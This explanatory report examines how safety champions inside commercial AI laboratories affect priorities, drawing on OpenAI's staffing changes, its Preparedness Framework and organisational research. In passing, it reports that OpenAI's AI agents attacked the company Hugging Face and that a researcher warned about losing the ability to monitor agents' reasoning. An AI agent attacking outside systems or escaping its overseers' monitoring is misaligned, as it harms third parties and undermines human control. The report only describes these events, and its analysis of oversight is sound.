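# How individual champions affect AI safety priorities inside commercial laboratories

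## What a safety champion is and how influence can be judged

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ people who press them to put safety ahead of speed and sales. Some are researchers, some manage teams, and a few helped found the company. Their influence on what their employers do is disputed, and two episodes at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggest opposite conclusions. In May 2024, the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, quit within days of each other. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the second resignation and the end of the team on the same day.

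OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written rules for testing models for severe risks, stayed in use despite changes to the Preparedness team, which assessed those risks. In 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head to other work. In July 2026, it split up the team, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI disputes the report. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, the company placed a model in the framework's highest risk level, Critical, for the first time.

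Neither episode alone shows whether the people involved influenced the company. To judge that, an observer has to know what the company had promised, what it did afterwards, and what other pressures it faced at the time.

### Champions, commitments and priorities

Management researchers have used the word "champion" since the 1960s for someone who takes up a new idea as a personal cause and promotes it well beyond what the job requires. The handbook chapter *Promotors and Champions of Innovation* points out that a champion may or may not be officially assigned to the project. A safety champion is a person inside a company who presses for safety work beyond what the job or the market demands, with or without formal authority. This definition is harder to apply to a head of safety, whose job is to press for safety. Such a manager counts as a champion if they push for more than would have satisfied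 their employer.

A safety commitment is a promise that outsiders or staff can check, such as a share of computing power, a test before release, or a condition for pausing. "We take safety seriously" does not qualify. A priority is what the company does when its aims conflict, and it shows in computing power, staff, launch dates and vetoes. A company that promised little can keep every commitment and still give safety a low priority.

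Champions differ a good deal in power. A researcher usually has no budget and cannot block a launch, so they rely on knowledge, the respect of colleagues and sometimes a public voice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them AI ethics workers at technology companies. It describes these workers as "ethics entrepreneurs" who lack authority and must persuade others to support safeguards. Silicon Valley firms tend to have flat hierarchies in which dialogue counts for more than rank, so a persuasive researcher can have a lot of influence.

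A company can immediately end such a researcher's influence from within by dismissing them, whatever its reasons. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that had investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face. Korbak believes he was dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken policies on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries their full statement.

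A safety manager has more means of influence: a team, some say over its budget, and a place in discussions before a launch. Senior leaders grant these and can take them away. Dylan Scandinaro came from the rival company Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness. About five months later, The Next Web reported that he was working on the implications of self-improving AI instead.

Co-founders may also have shares, a board seat and the loyalty of early staff, but these do not always give them enough influence. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led Superalignment, was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a member of the board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever was rarely seen in public until he resigned. A co-founder who is also chief executive, however, makes the final decisions and has no superior in management to persuade.

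### How a laboratory divides compute, staff and launch approval

Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, is scarce at every large AI company. Processors cannot train the next model or serve customers while they are running safety tests, so decisions about who gets machines first reveal a company's priorities better than its mission statement does. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI widened its automatic monitoring of what its models do with software tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring requires an estimated 20% on top of the computing power that the monitored models use. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to newly secured systems ahead of other research, while a significant number of other workloads waited.

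Staffing decisions cover reporting lines as well as headcount. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. When one executive is responsible for both, that executive may settle conflicts between research speed and caution that a head of safety could previously have taken to more senior leaders. There is also a reasonable case for merging them, because safety staff who work beside the engineers learn of problems sooner than a separate department does. Job titles are little help in judging the merger's effect, since by August an OpenAI spokesperson was again naming a head of safety, Saachi Jain.

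Launch approval is the best documented of the three, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the steps. Staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities and record the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the panel reviews a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends release, further testing or stronger protection. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A board committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it.

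A champion on that panel can argue a position and leave a written record of it, but cannot veto a decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members for one-year terms, choose the chair, and decide how much money and staff the safeguards get. They may also make decisions without the panel, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, so a leader who overrules the panel runs some risk that colleagues will find out.

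Safety decisions no longer arise only at public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. A champion who can raise concerns only before a public launch may do so after the company has already been using the model internally.

### Channels of influence

Formal authority is the most direct way for a champion to influence safety priorities. Someone who approves launches can delay them, and someone who controls a budget can fund safety work without asking permission. Very few champions have either power across a whole company, so most have to influence other people's decisions.

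Expertise helps a safety champion gain influence when others cannot do without it. Every model that falls under OpenAI's framework needs capability tests before release, and only a limited number of people know how to design those tests and tell a real result from a misleading one. But a laboratory can need experts without following their advice. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

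Agenda-setting comes earlier, when a laboratory chooses which dangers to measure. OpenAI tracks three areas under its framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger on this list gets tests, a threshold and a report to the advisory group. OpenAI took persuasion off the list when it revised the framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the change as no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that its usage rules and investigations of misuse would deal with it. Someone who wins an argument over such a definition also settles many later arguments about which dangers to track.

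Recruitment works more slowly. A respected researcher attracts others who want to work on the same problem. These recruits can continue the work, but they can also leave when the researcher does. Li, Hausknecht and Dragoni (2020) studied work units in other kinds of organisation and found that resignations jumped after a high-performing leader left, then kept rising over the longer term.

A champion who writes rules can influence people who join the company later. OpenAI's framework assigns duties to roles, so a Capabilities Report goes to the advisory group regardless of who is on it. However, leaders can rewrite these rules, and OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year.

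A champion can also threaten to leave. The force of the threat depends on how hard the person is to replace, how many colleagues would follow, and how bad the exit would look. Champions lose most of this leverage once they resign. The effect of such threats is hard to study because when one works, the champion stays and there is nothing to report. The resignations that reach the newspapers are therefore disproportionately cases where the threat failed or nobody made it.

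### What can survive a departure

A champion's team, written rule and practice can each outlast the champion, and each needs a separate check. The team survives if a group with a comparable remit and staff goes on working. The written rule survives if the document is still in force and still contains the clause that mattered. The practice survives if people still run the test, delay the launch or use the compute.

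A safety practice can easily be separated from the team that carries it out. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, OpenAI gave the Preparedness team the job of evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks and reporting on them to the advisory group. A company could later give those tasks to several other teams, and the practice might continue without the original team. It could also keep the team's name but take away its tasks.

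A rule can keep its title while its contents change, as the removal of persuasion shows. It can also stay in force but require very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the claim in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework's wording demands, encourages, discourages or merely allows. If that claim is correct, the framework's survival is weak evidence about what OpenAI's staff do.

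Researchers who study organisations call this kind of gap decoupling. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) defines it as a difference between stated policy and day-to-day practice. Ali and colleagues describe another form, in which staff follow the policy but it does little to achieve its intended result. A laboratory that ran every safety test on schedule but never changed a launch because of one would be an example.

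### Four possible outcomes

Any case can go into a simple grid. "Leaves" here includes dismissal and reassignment, meaning a move to other work inside the same company.

| | The company keeps the commitment | The company breaks the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **The champion stays** | The champion may be holding the company to its word, or the company may have wanted to keep it anyway | The champion lacked the power to prevent the breach, or accepted it |
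| **The champion leaves** | Something else sustains the commitment: a rule, a successor, outside pressure, or the fact that keeping it costs little | The commitment may have depended on the champion, or the company may have turned away from it before the exit |

Every cell allows more than one explanation, so a single case proves little, and comparing cases gives better evidence. If champions matter, companies under similar pressure should break commitments more often after a champion leaves than while one is in place. This comparison is rough at best, because only a handful of companies build frontier models (the most capable of their time) and each has had few prominent champions.

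Dates matter as much as outcomes when classifying a case. If the company broke its promise in March and the champion resigned in May, the case belongs first in the top right cell, because the champion was still there when their influence failed. The same case may also need different entries for the team, the rule and the practice.

It also matters whether the commitment was ever tested. OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it wrote in April 2025 that none of its models had reached that level. Up to then, the promise had not required the company to halt anything, so it was easy to keep with or without a champion.

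### Why influence is hard to infer

The most serious difficulty is reverse causation. A champion may leave because the company has already changed course, and when safety work then shrinks, the departure looks like the cause. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he said he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about "core priorities for quite some time" and that safety had lost ground to products over the past years. If he is right, much of the change came before he left, and the end of his team was a late sign of it. His account is one side of a dispute, but the order of events he describes is plausible, and an outsider who looked only at what happened after his resignation would miss it.

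Economists and management scholars have the same problem when they study executives in general, who often leave because a firm is doing badly or expects to. In *Executive turnover*, Gjerløv-Juel (2019) avoided this problem by studying 516 top managers in Denmark who died unexpectedly. A sudden death is unrelated to the firm's prospects, so if firms that lost a manager this way then do worse than similar firms, the loss is the likely reason. She found that sales and employment grew more slowly afterwards. Nothing comparable exists for safety champions, who nearly always leave through resignation, reassignment or dismissal, all of which can result from the dispute whose outcome is being judged.

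Other pressures also change a lab's priorities. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The pause could be partly due to staff who argued for it, the framework's thresholds, or the embarrassment and danger of the July attack. OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the attack, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and The Next Web noted that the company had not said who made the August decision. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a champion was responsible for the pause.

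Competition usually pushes toward weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. A champion inside OpenAI could therefore lose a safeguard because of another company's decision.

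Finally, successes rarely become public. A harm that did not happen produces no figure for a quarterly review, and the people who know why a launch slipped are often not free to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. Resignations and dismissals, however, reach the press within days, so the public record probably overrepresents champions who lost.

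## What research on other organisations shows about losing a key person

Researchers have followed hundreds of founders, chief executives and leading scientists in other organisations, a much larger sample than the few AI laboratories can offer. Some managed to separate the effect of losing a person from the effect of the troubles that made the person leave. Almost none of this work concerns safety, so applying it to AI laboratories takes some care.

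### How people with little authority influence an organisation

The idea of the champion began with Schön's (1963) *Champions for Radical New Inventions*, which asked why inventors in small companies, large corporations and military laboratories had such trouble selling truly new products to the American military. Innovation tends to conflict with efficiency, so an organisation that runs smoothly will resist a radical idea even when nobody there dislikes it. Schön's champion gets the idea past that resistance. According to the Japanese review *Product Champion Who Makes the Implementation of Innovative Ideas*, Schön defined the champion as someone with authority or prestige who knows how to use a company's informal system and relationships, and whose influence reaches beyond one specialty.

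Howell and Higgins (1990), in *Champions of Technological Innovation*, used questionnaires and interviews to compare 25 champions with 25 matched non-champions. The champions took more risks, tried to influence other people more often, and used a wider range of tactics. This leaves open whether the tactics work. *The determinants and effects of tactics used by champions of technological innovation*, which draws on 53 champions and team members in four large firms, notes that little research had measured champions' impact on their projects.

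*Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior* found that champions obtained resources for their projects and protected them from termination, but were just as likely to support a poor project as a good one. If the same is true in AI companies, winning a large share of compute shows that a safety champion is persuasive, and separate evidence is needed to judge the quality of the research.

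The same study covers antagonists, who oppose a project in a friendly way. They did not appear to affect a project's resources or whether it was terminated. Safety champions often act as both champions and antagonists. They are champions in Schön's sense when they ask for compute for a safety team, but when they ask for a launch to wait, they are opposing a project that other people are championing, and on this evidence are less likely to succeed.

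Before any of this can happen, senior managers have to notice the problem. Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and their colleagues call trying to get senior managers' attention "issue selling". In their 1997 paper *Reading the wind*, middle managers most often said that top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture made them willing to raise an issue, while fear of the consequences put them off. Leaders who seem uninterested may therefore hear few warnings, even if they never silence anyone.

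*Moves that matter* (2001), by Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, draws on 82 accounts of issue selling. The managers thought it mattered how they packaged an issue, whom they involved and when they raised it. They also relied on detailed knowledge of their own organisation, which a successor would need time to acquire. The evidence is fairly thin, because the accounts record what the managers believed had worked. They also all came from 42 mid-level managers at one nonprofit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*.

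*Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (Meyerson and Scully, 1995) describes "tempered radicals", people who are committed both to their employer and to a cause at odds with its culture. They work through small wins, which are changes modest enough for the organisation to accept and which they can build on later. They risk compromising a little each time until not much of the cause is left. The paper draws on examples and experience, and does not measure how often small wins lead to larger change.

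The business scholars O'Connor, Corbett and Peters conducted more than 600 interviews with innovators at companies including Corning, DuPont and GE. They concluded that a healthy organisation cannot rely on lone champions for innovation, according to Babson Thought & Action, which was promoting their book. Interviews at companies known for innovation cannot prove this, because they do not show how similar companies that relied on lone champions fared.

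### Managers who move between firms

Economists have studied people with much more authority than most safety champions. They cannot tell whether a chief executive matters just by comparing firms, because a firm's low borrowing could be due to its chief executive, its industry or its history. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) dealt with this by tracking top managers who moved from one firm to another. Its method estimates a baseline for each firm and an adjustment, called a fixed effect, for each manager. If two firms both borrow more than usual while the same person is in charge, the method attributes the extra borrowing to that person.

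*Managing With Style* found manager effects in a wide range of decisions, and these effects explained a significant part of the differences between firms in investment, finance and organisation. Executives from earlier generations were on average more conservative, and those with an MBA followed more aggressive strategies. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, used the same approach and found that individual managers also help explain how strongly a firm is exposed to swings in the whole market.

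This is good evidence that firms behave differently under different managers, but weaker evidence that the managers cause the difference, because boards choose managers. A board that has already decided to expand will probably hire someone known for expanding, and the new policy will then appear to come from the new manager. The method also leaves out anyone who has worked at only one firm.

Both problems would affect a similar study of AI laboratories. Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to run Preparedness at OpenAI is the kind of event such a study would examine, but there have been very few such moves. If OpenAI had tightened its testing after he arrived, that would not show that he caused the change, because its leaders might have hired him when they already wanted stricter testing.

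### Why an unexpected death is better evidence than a resignation

Comparing organisations that lost a key person with those that did not can mislead researchers about even the direction of the effect. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) found that venture-backed start-ups that replaced a founder tended to perform worse. But struggling start-ups may be more likely to replace their founders, so Ewens and Marx also used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which limit an employee's freedom to join a rival. These changes affected founder replacements by making outside executives easier or harder to hire, and they did not depend on how any one start-up was doing. With this method, replacing the founder seemed to improve performance.

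Deaths can solve the same problem. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The effect of losing someone is the difference between what happened to the firm and what would have happened if the person had stayed. Nobody can observe the firm with the person still there, so researchers use similar firms as a stand-in.
2. After a resignation, the similar firms are an unreliable stand-in, because the firm that lost someone may already have been changing course. After an unexpected death they are a better one, because the date of the death does not depend on the firm's plans.
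3. Researchers measure the change in each group from before the death to after it, and subtract one from the other. If sales fall by 10% in the firms that lost someone and rise by 5% in the others, they attribute a loss of 15 percentage points to the death.
4. They check that the two groups followed similar paths before the death. If the firms that lost someone were already declining, the comparison is suspect.

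Gjerløv-Juel's study of Danish managers, described earlier, relies on this reasoning. However, a death differs from a resignation. Someone who resigns may have time to train a successor and write down what they know. They can also criticise the company in public or take their ideas to a rival. Estimates from deaths are therefore a better guide to how much a person mattered while they were at the firm than to all the effects of a champion quitting.

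### Founders who died

Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, studied 16,127 Norwegian companies that had at least one employee in their first year and a founder who owned more than half of the company. In 205 of them, the founder died before the end of 2010. Becker and Hvide paired each of these with a similar company that had started in the same year. The founder's death reduced the company's chance of survival by about 25% and doubled the probability of bankruptcy. After four or five years, there was still no sign of the recovery that Becker and Hvide had expected to follow an initial dip.

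Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* describes the study's later, expanded sample as 73,000 firms whose founders had held at least 10% of the shares at the start. The published article, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), uses nearly 1,500 deaths. After a founder's death, small start-ups were more likely to close, and sales at larger ones fell by about 60% on average.

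Any sudden change of leader could cause some of this damage. To check, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of those who had not, and found that the founders' deaths did much more harm. The harm was also smaller when the founder had only invested money and did not work at the company, so much of it seems to come from losing the founder's day-to-day work.

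Established companies appear to depend less on one person. Becker and Hvide summarise research by Bennedsen and colleagues in which operating return on assets, a measure of profitability, fell by about one percentage point around a chief executive's death. A chief executive's long hospital stay had an effect of similar size. Becker and Hvide also cite a 1985 study of 53 American listed companies by Johnson and colleagues, in which share prices fell on average when a chief executive died but rose if the chief executive was also the founder. Investors may have thought some founders had stayed too long.

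The evidence is less clear on when a company stops depending on its founder. In the first version of the Norwegian study, the effects were weaker in firms more than seven years old. The largest fifth of firms showed no effect, but even these were tiny by the standards of an AI laboratory, since the next group down had only five to eight employees. In the larger version, firms over eight years old still suffered a severe and lasting fall in sales.

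### Scientific fields after a leading figure dies

A safety researcher has more in common with a senior scientist than with a majority owner. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used an algorithm to find articles on the same topics as the papers each scientist had led in the last five years of life, and treated each cluster of articles as a subfield. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading figure with 31,142 similar ones whose leading figures were still alive.

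Total output in the affected subfields rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Articles by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while articles by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the extra articles by non-collaborators made up for the decline among collaborators. Research grants followed the same pattern.

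The number of newcomers' articles among the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere and were less likely to cite the scientist who had died.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the scientists had deliberately kept outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Most of the growth in outsiders' output occurred where the dead scientist had been especially eminent, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. Allies still seemed to matter after the death, since outsiders' output showed no clear rise where more of the scientist's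 collaborators sat on grant panels. This comparison is only a correlation, because deaths were not random with respect to who had allies on the panels.

About half of the scientists died after a long illness, which gave them time to prepare successors. This weakened an argument that relies on the deaths being unexpected, so Azoulay and colleagues analysed sudden and anticipated deaths separately. The main results held for both.

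The fall in collaborators' work is the more worrying finding for a laboratory. A safety programme usually consists of one leader and a group of close collaborators, so it could lose much of its output even if the company cut nothing. The rise in newcomers' work is less likely to carry over to a company. In American biology, the grant money was still there after the scientist died, and anyone could apply for it. In a company, senior leaders decide who gets a departing champion's compute and staff, and they may choose product teams. New safety researchers can replace the old ones only if the company keeps the budget for safety.

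### Early choices that last

People can also have a lasting effect on how a company is organised. James Baron, Michael Hannan and colleagues followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley, starting in the 1990s. They asked how the founders had originally planned to retain staff, choose new employees and coordinate work. Some founders relied on a strong shared culture and hired people who fitted it, while others wanted formal roles and written procedures. Companies that began with the bureaucratic model later had more managers and administrators for their size than those that began with the culture-based one.

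In *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that changing a company's original organisational model increased staff turnover, especially among the longest-serving employees, and that the turnover then hurt the company's performance. This suggests another reason why several early safety staff might leave a laboratory at about the same time. They may have joined a research organisation that later became a product company.

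A company's basic business idea can outlast its managers. Becker and Hvide cite a study by Kaplan and colleagues of fast-growing companies that later went public. Between first receiving venture funding and going public, almost none changed their line of business, although their management teams changed quite often. But every new manager has a reason to keep a line of business because it brings in money, whereas a safety commitment usually costs money and may need someone to defend it each time the company sets a budget.

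These studies of managers, founders and scientists measure investment, sales, survival, staffing and publications. None measures whether a company's promise to cut emissions or improve working conditions survives a new chief executive. Such a promise would be a closer parallel to an AI safety commitment, because it too can cost a company money and depend on who is in charge. Researchers could adapt Bertrand and Schoar's method by following executives from firm to firm and recording which promises each firm kept. They would still have to account for boards that choose a new chief executive because they want to drop the old promises.

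### What should carry over to AI laboratories

The warning about resignations applies fully to AI laboratories. If venture-backed start-ups appear to suffer from replacing founders when they may benefit, a fall in safety work after a champion resigns is weak evidence that the resignation caused it. The findings on issue selling probably apply too, since employees anywhere have to judge whether their superiors will listen. Silicon Valley's flat hierarchies may make that easier, but a researcher still needs someone who controls a budget to agree.

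Losing a key person is also likely to harm close collaborators in AI laboratories, and the harm might be worse there because few people have the skills to lead safety research on frontier models and rival companies compete for them. Li and colleagues also found that resignations spread after a high performer leaves. A laboratory that loses a safety leader may therefore lose part of the team as well, and have trouble hiring replacements. However, a researcher who resigns can continue the work at a rival, so the loss to one company may be larger than the loss to the field.

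There is a theoretical reason to expect individuals to matter more in AI than in most industries. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, argue that managers in complex environments direct their limited attention in ways that amplify small differences in expertise, so two firms with slightly different managers can end up behaving very differently. In simpler environments, attention reduces those differences. Frontier AI is complex, but the argument is about people who control what a firm pays attention to, so it applies much better to a chief executive than to a safety researcher.

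These effects are probably not the same size at AI laboratories. The 60% fall in sales is an average for the larger start-ups in the Norwegian study, which are far smaller than the leading laboratories. Safety champions at those laboratories also rarely own or run the company. Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to any one of so few firms. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where research needs so much specialised equipment that a few large teams dominate. Frontier AI is closer to big science than to the small, fairly independent groups they studied.

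Very fast growth makes early choices harder to preserve. The companies Baron and Hannan studied were also young and growing, and their founders' models still had lasting effects, so a laboratory's early safety culture could persist. But if a laboratory doubles its staff in a year, half of its employees are new, and many may never have met the people who shaped that culture. The laboratory would then have to rely more on written rules and training, and less on personal contact, to pass it on.

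The biggest difference between losing a founder and losing a safety champion may be that safety is harder to measure than sales. When a founder dies, everyone left at the company wants sales to recover and can check the figures each month. After a safety champion leaves, the remaining leaders may not share the champion's goals, and even if they do, they have no comparable figure to check. A weaker team can run the same tests and file the same reports while missing problems that the old team would have caught.

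## Interviews with responsible-AI staff, and the teams that were cut

Safety champions at AI laboratories most closely resemble the "responsible AI" staff that large technology companies began hiring in about 2018. The label broadly covers work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. Researchers have interviewed many of these staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and 106 of those studies used interviews.

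Interviews, unlike sales figures, can show how a champion gets a colleague to cooperate. They are much weaker evidence of the champion's effect, because the champion is usually the one describing it. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments.

### Persuading people who already agree

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Four worked in machine learning outside responsible AI, and most of the others were current or former ethics workers, who had met little open opposition. "Kate" (all names are pseudonyms) said that everyone she approached was happy to help. Ethics workers ran into trouble when a recommendation required giving something up. "Morgan", a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back a team that was getting in the way of somebody's launch.

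Ali and colleagues explain this with the theory of decoupling. In the classic version, an organisation under outside pressure sets up formal structures that make it look legitimate, while its staff carry on much as before. A school principal can announce a plan to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Later theorists added that a company under close public scrutiny cannot safely ignore its own policy, so it tends to follow it to little effect. This is more likely when results are hard to measure and when the pressure comes from employees who champion an outside cause, both of which are true of AI ethics.

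Ethics entrepreneurs try to close the gap themselves, which the theory allows individuals to do. "Dave" would find out who had the most influence on a product team, then work with its manager and an engineer to decide who needed to be there when he presented his results. Kate very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. These forms of issue selling sometimes worked, but the outcome varied with the personalities involved, and ethics workers sometimes gave up on teams that showed no interest. This kind of influence is likely to be lost when the person who built the relationships leaves.

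Responsible-AI work may also reach less of the company than its advocates think. "Siva", a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team or noticed an ethical problem around a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company.

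### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

The ethics workers described three barriers. The most basic was that product managers controlled the time and money. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. By then, a serious objection meant a delay. If the problem was in the training data, fixing it also meant paying for new data, and ethics workers sometimes had to ask the product team to cover this from its own budget. "Gabriel", who had a background in philosophy, thought that most of the anger at ethics reviews would disappear if the reviews happened early enough to shape the project.

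Measurement was the next barrier, because companies judge teams by a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics rarely has one. "James," an intern at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged, was asked to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by restraining it. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company's default was to keep pursuing engagement.

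Engineers wanted to know what fairness score counted as a pass, such as 80% or 85%, but often there was no answer. When a threshold is written down, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, engineers know it in advance, although someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed it.

The third barrier was constant reorganisation. Many software companies use "Agile" development, which breaks work into small tasks and allows frequent changes of direction, and some change their organisation charts just as often. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports a similar loss of knowledge. Ethics workers who tried to catalogue their companies' AI models said that in some cases nobody fully understood a model from end to end, because its original developers had left.

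A reorganisation can weaken ethics work even if no one intends it to. It breaks up relationships that took months to build, and ethics staff have to start again with people who owe them nothing. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a company wanted to sideline its ethics staff or just reshuffles everyone every six months.

### Who carries the risk

If a company has no formal process for stopping a launch, an individual employee has to take responsibility for trying to stop it. "Sam" said that being vocal about slowing down was risky because it was not part of the process. Promotions went to people who met deadlines and improved the headline figures, so a colleague who stopped to deal with an ethical problem could also miss out on promotion.

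Dave quit a company where he had started the AI ethics work himself. He realised that if a serious problem appeared close to or after a launch, he would be the one to find it and might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. By his own account, he left because the job gave him responsibility without authority, a more ordinary reason than most public resignations suggest. Outsiders might have thought he was reacting to a change of policy.

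Ali and colleagues argue that people from marginalised backgrounds take a greater risk when they raise concerns. "Ayesha", a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, felt she had to speak up when something terrible was happening, and then had to be diplomatic with people who attacked her for it. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. Deng and colleagues find a similar but slower problem across many studies. Small teams take on work beyond their formal roles and burn out, and some colleagues choose better-funded projects.

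In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) found that even relatively powerful software engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, because of personal insecurity and their organisations' incentives. The study draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents, including people at non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. Widder and colleagues conclude that employees need help building collective power as well as spotting problems.

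*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, gives a somewhat more hopeful picture. The developers had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on, but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. This could be consistent with the less hopeful findings if those concern larger decisions. A developer may be able to change how a feature handles personal data without asking anyone, but have no say over whether the company sells the product to an army.

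Most developers are not champions. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers in which over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most also said they would ignore it if their work put them in a compromising position.

### What becomes routine and what changes products

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly serve other businesses. The researchers asked separately about the adoption of ethics practices and their effect on products, because a company can adopt a practice without letting it affect a product.

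Technical tools tended to become routine in the same way. An ethics team would build a measure of something such as unfair treatment for one product, test it there, and then rewrite it for other teams. If it proved useful, the team added it to the company's central software. Engineers comparing two versions of a product would then see the fairness figures beside the business figures, even if no one from the ethics team was involved.

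Pre-release reviews developed more slowly. They were voluntary at first, and one participant described "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. They became mandatory once senior leaders backed them. Some companies placed them alongside existing privacy and security reviews, so product teams came to expect them and had to think about possible harms in advance.

Product changes were much harder to get. One participant, whose team had put a fairness measure into the company's testing platform, said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before release was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. A product team can measure a problem with very little effort, but fixing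 it may take engineers away from features or delay the launch.

Ethics staff did influence product teams in three ways. The most effective was citing the law, since a lawyer who said that a regulation required something could overrule executives no matter how many objected. Staff could also present a problem as a product fault, for example by arguing that customers would not buy a language model that made things up. In a crisis, such as a scandal or a tense election, companies gave them unusual freedom to act quickly. This freedom was temporary, although one engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content led to a broader permanent project.

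Problems outside these categories mostly went unaddressed. A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix made if it hurt the product and the company faced no near-term legal risk. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version a company can release. Even successful arguments had drawbacks. One participant's team moved from transparency to legal compliance, and the participant felt that it now served the company and its regulators instead of users.

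Ahlawat and colleagues also concluded that support from senior leaders matters more for organisational practices, such as release reviews, than for technical ones. An ethics team can build a measuring tool if one product team is willing to try it, but a compulsory review needs several departments to agree. If so, when a champion leaves, their tools should be the most likely to survive, followed by their reviews and then their influence on decisions. This is only an inference, because Ahlawat and colleagues did not follow any practice through a champion's departure.

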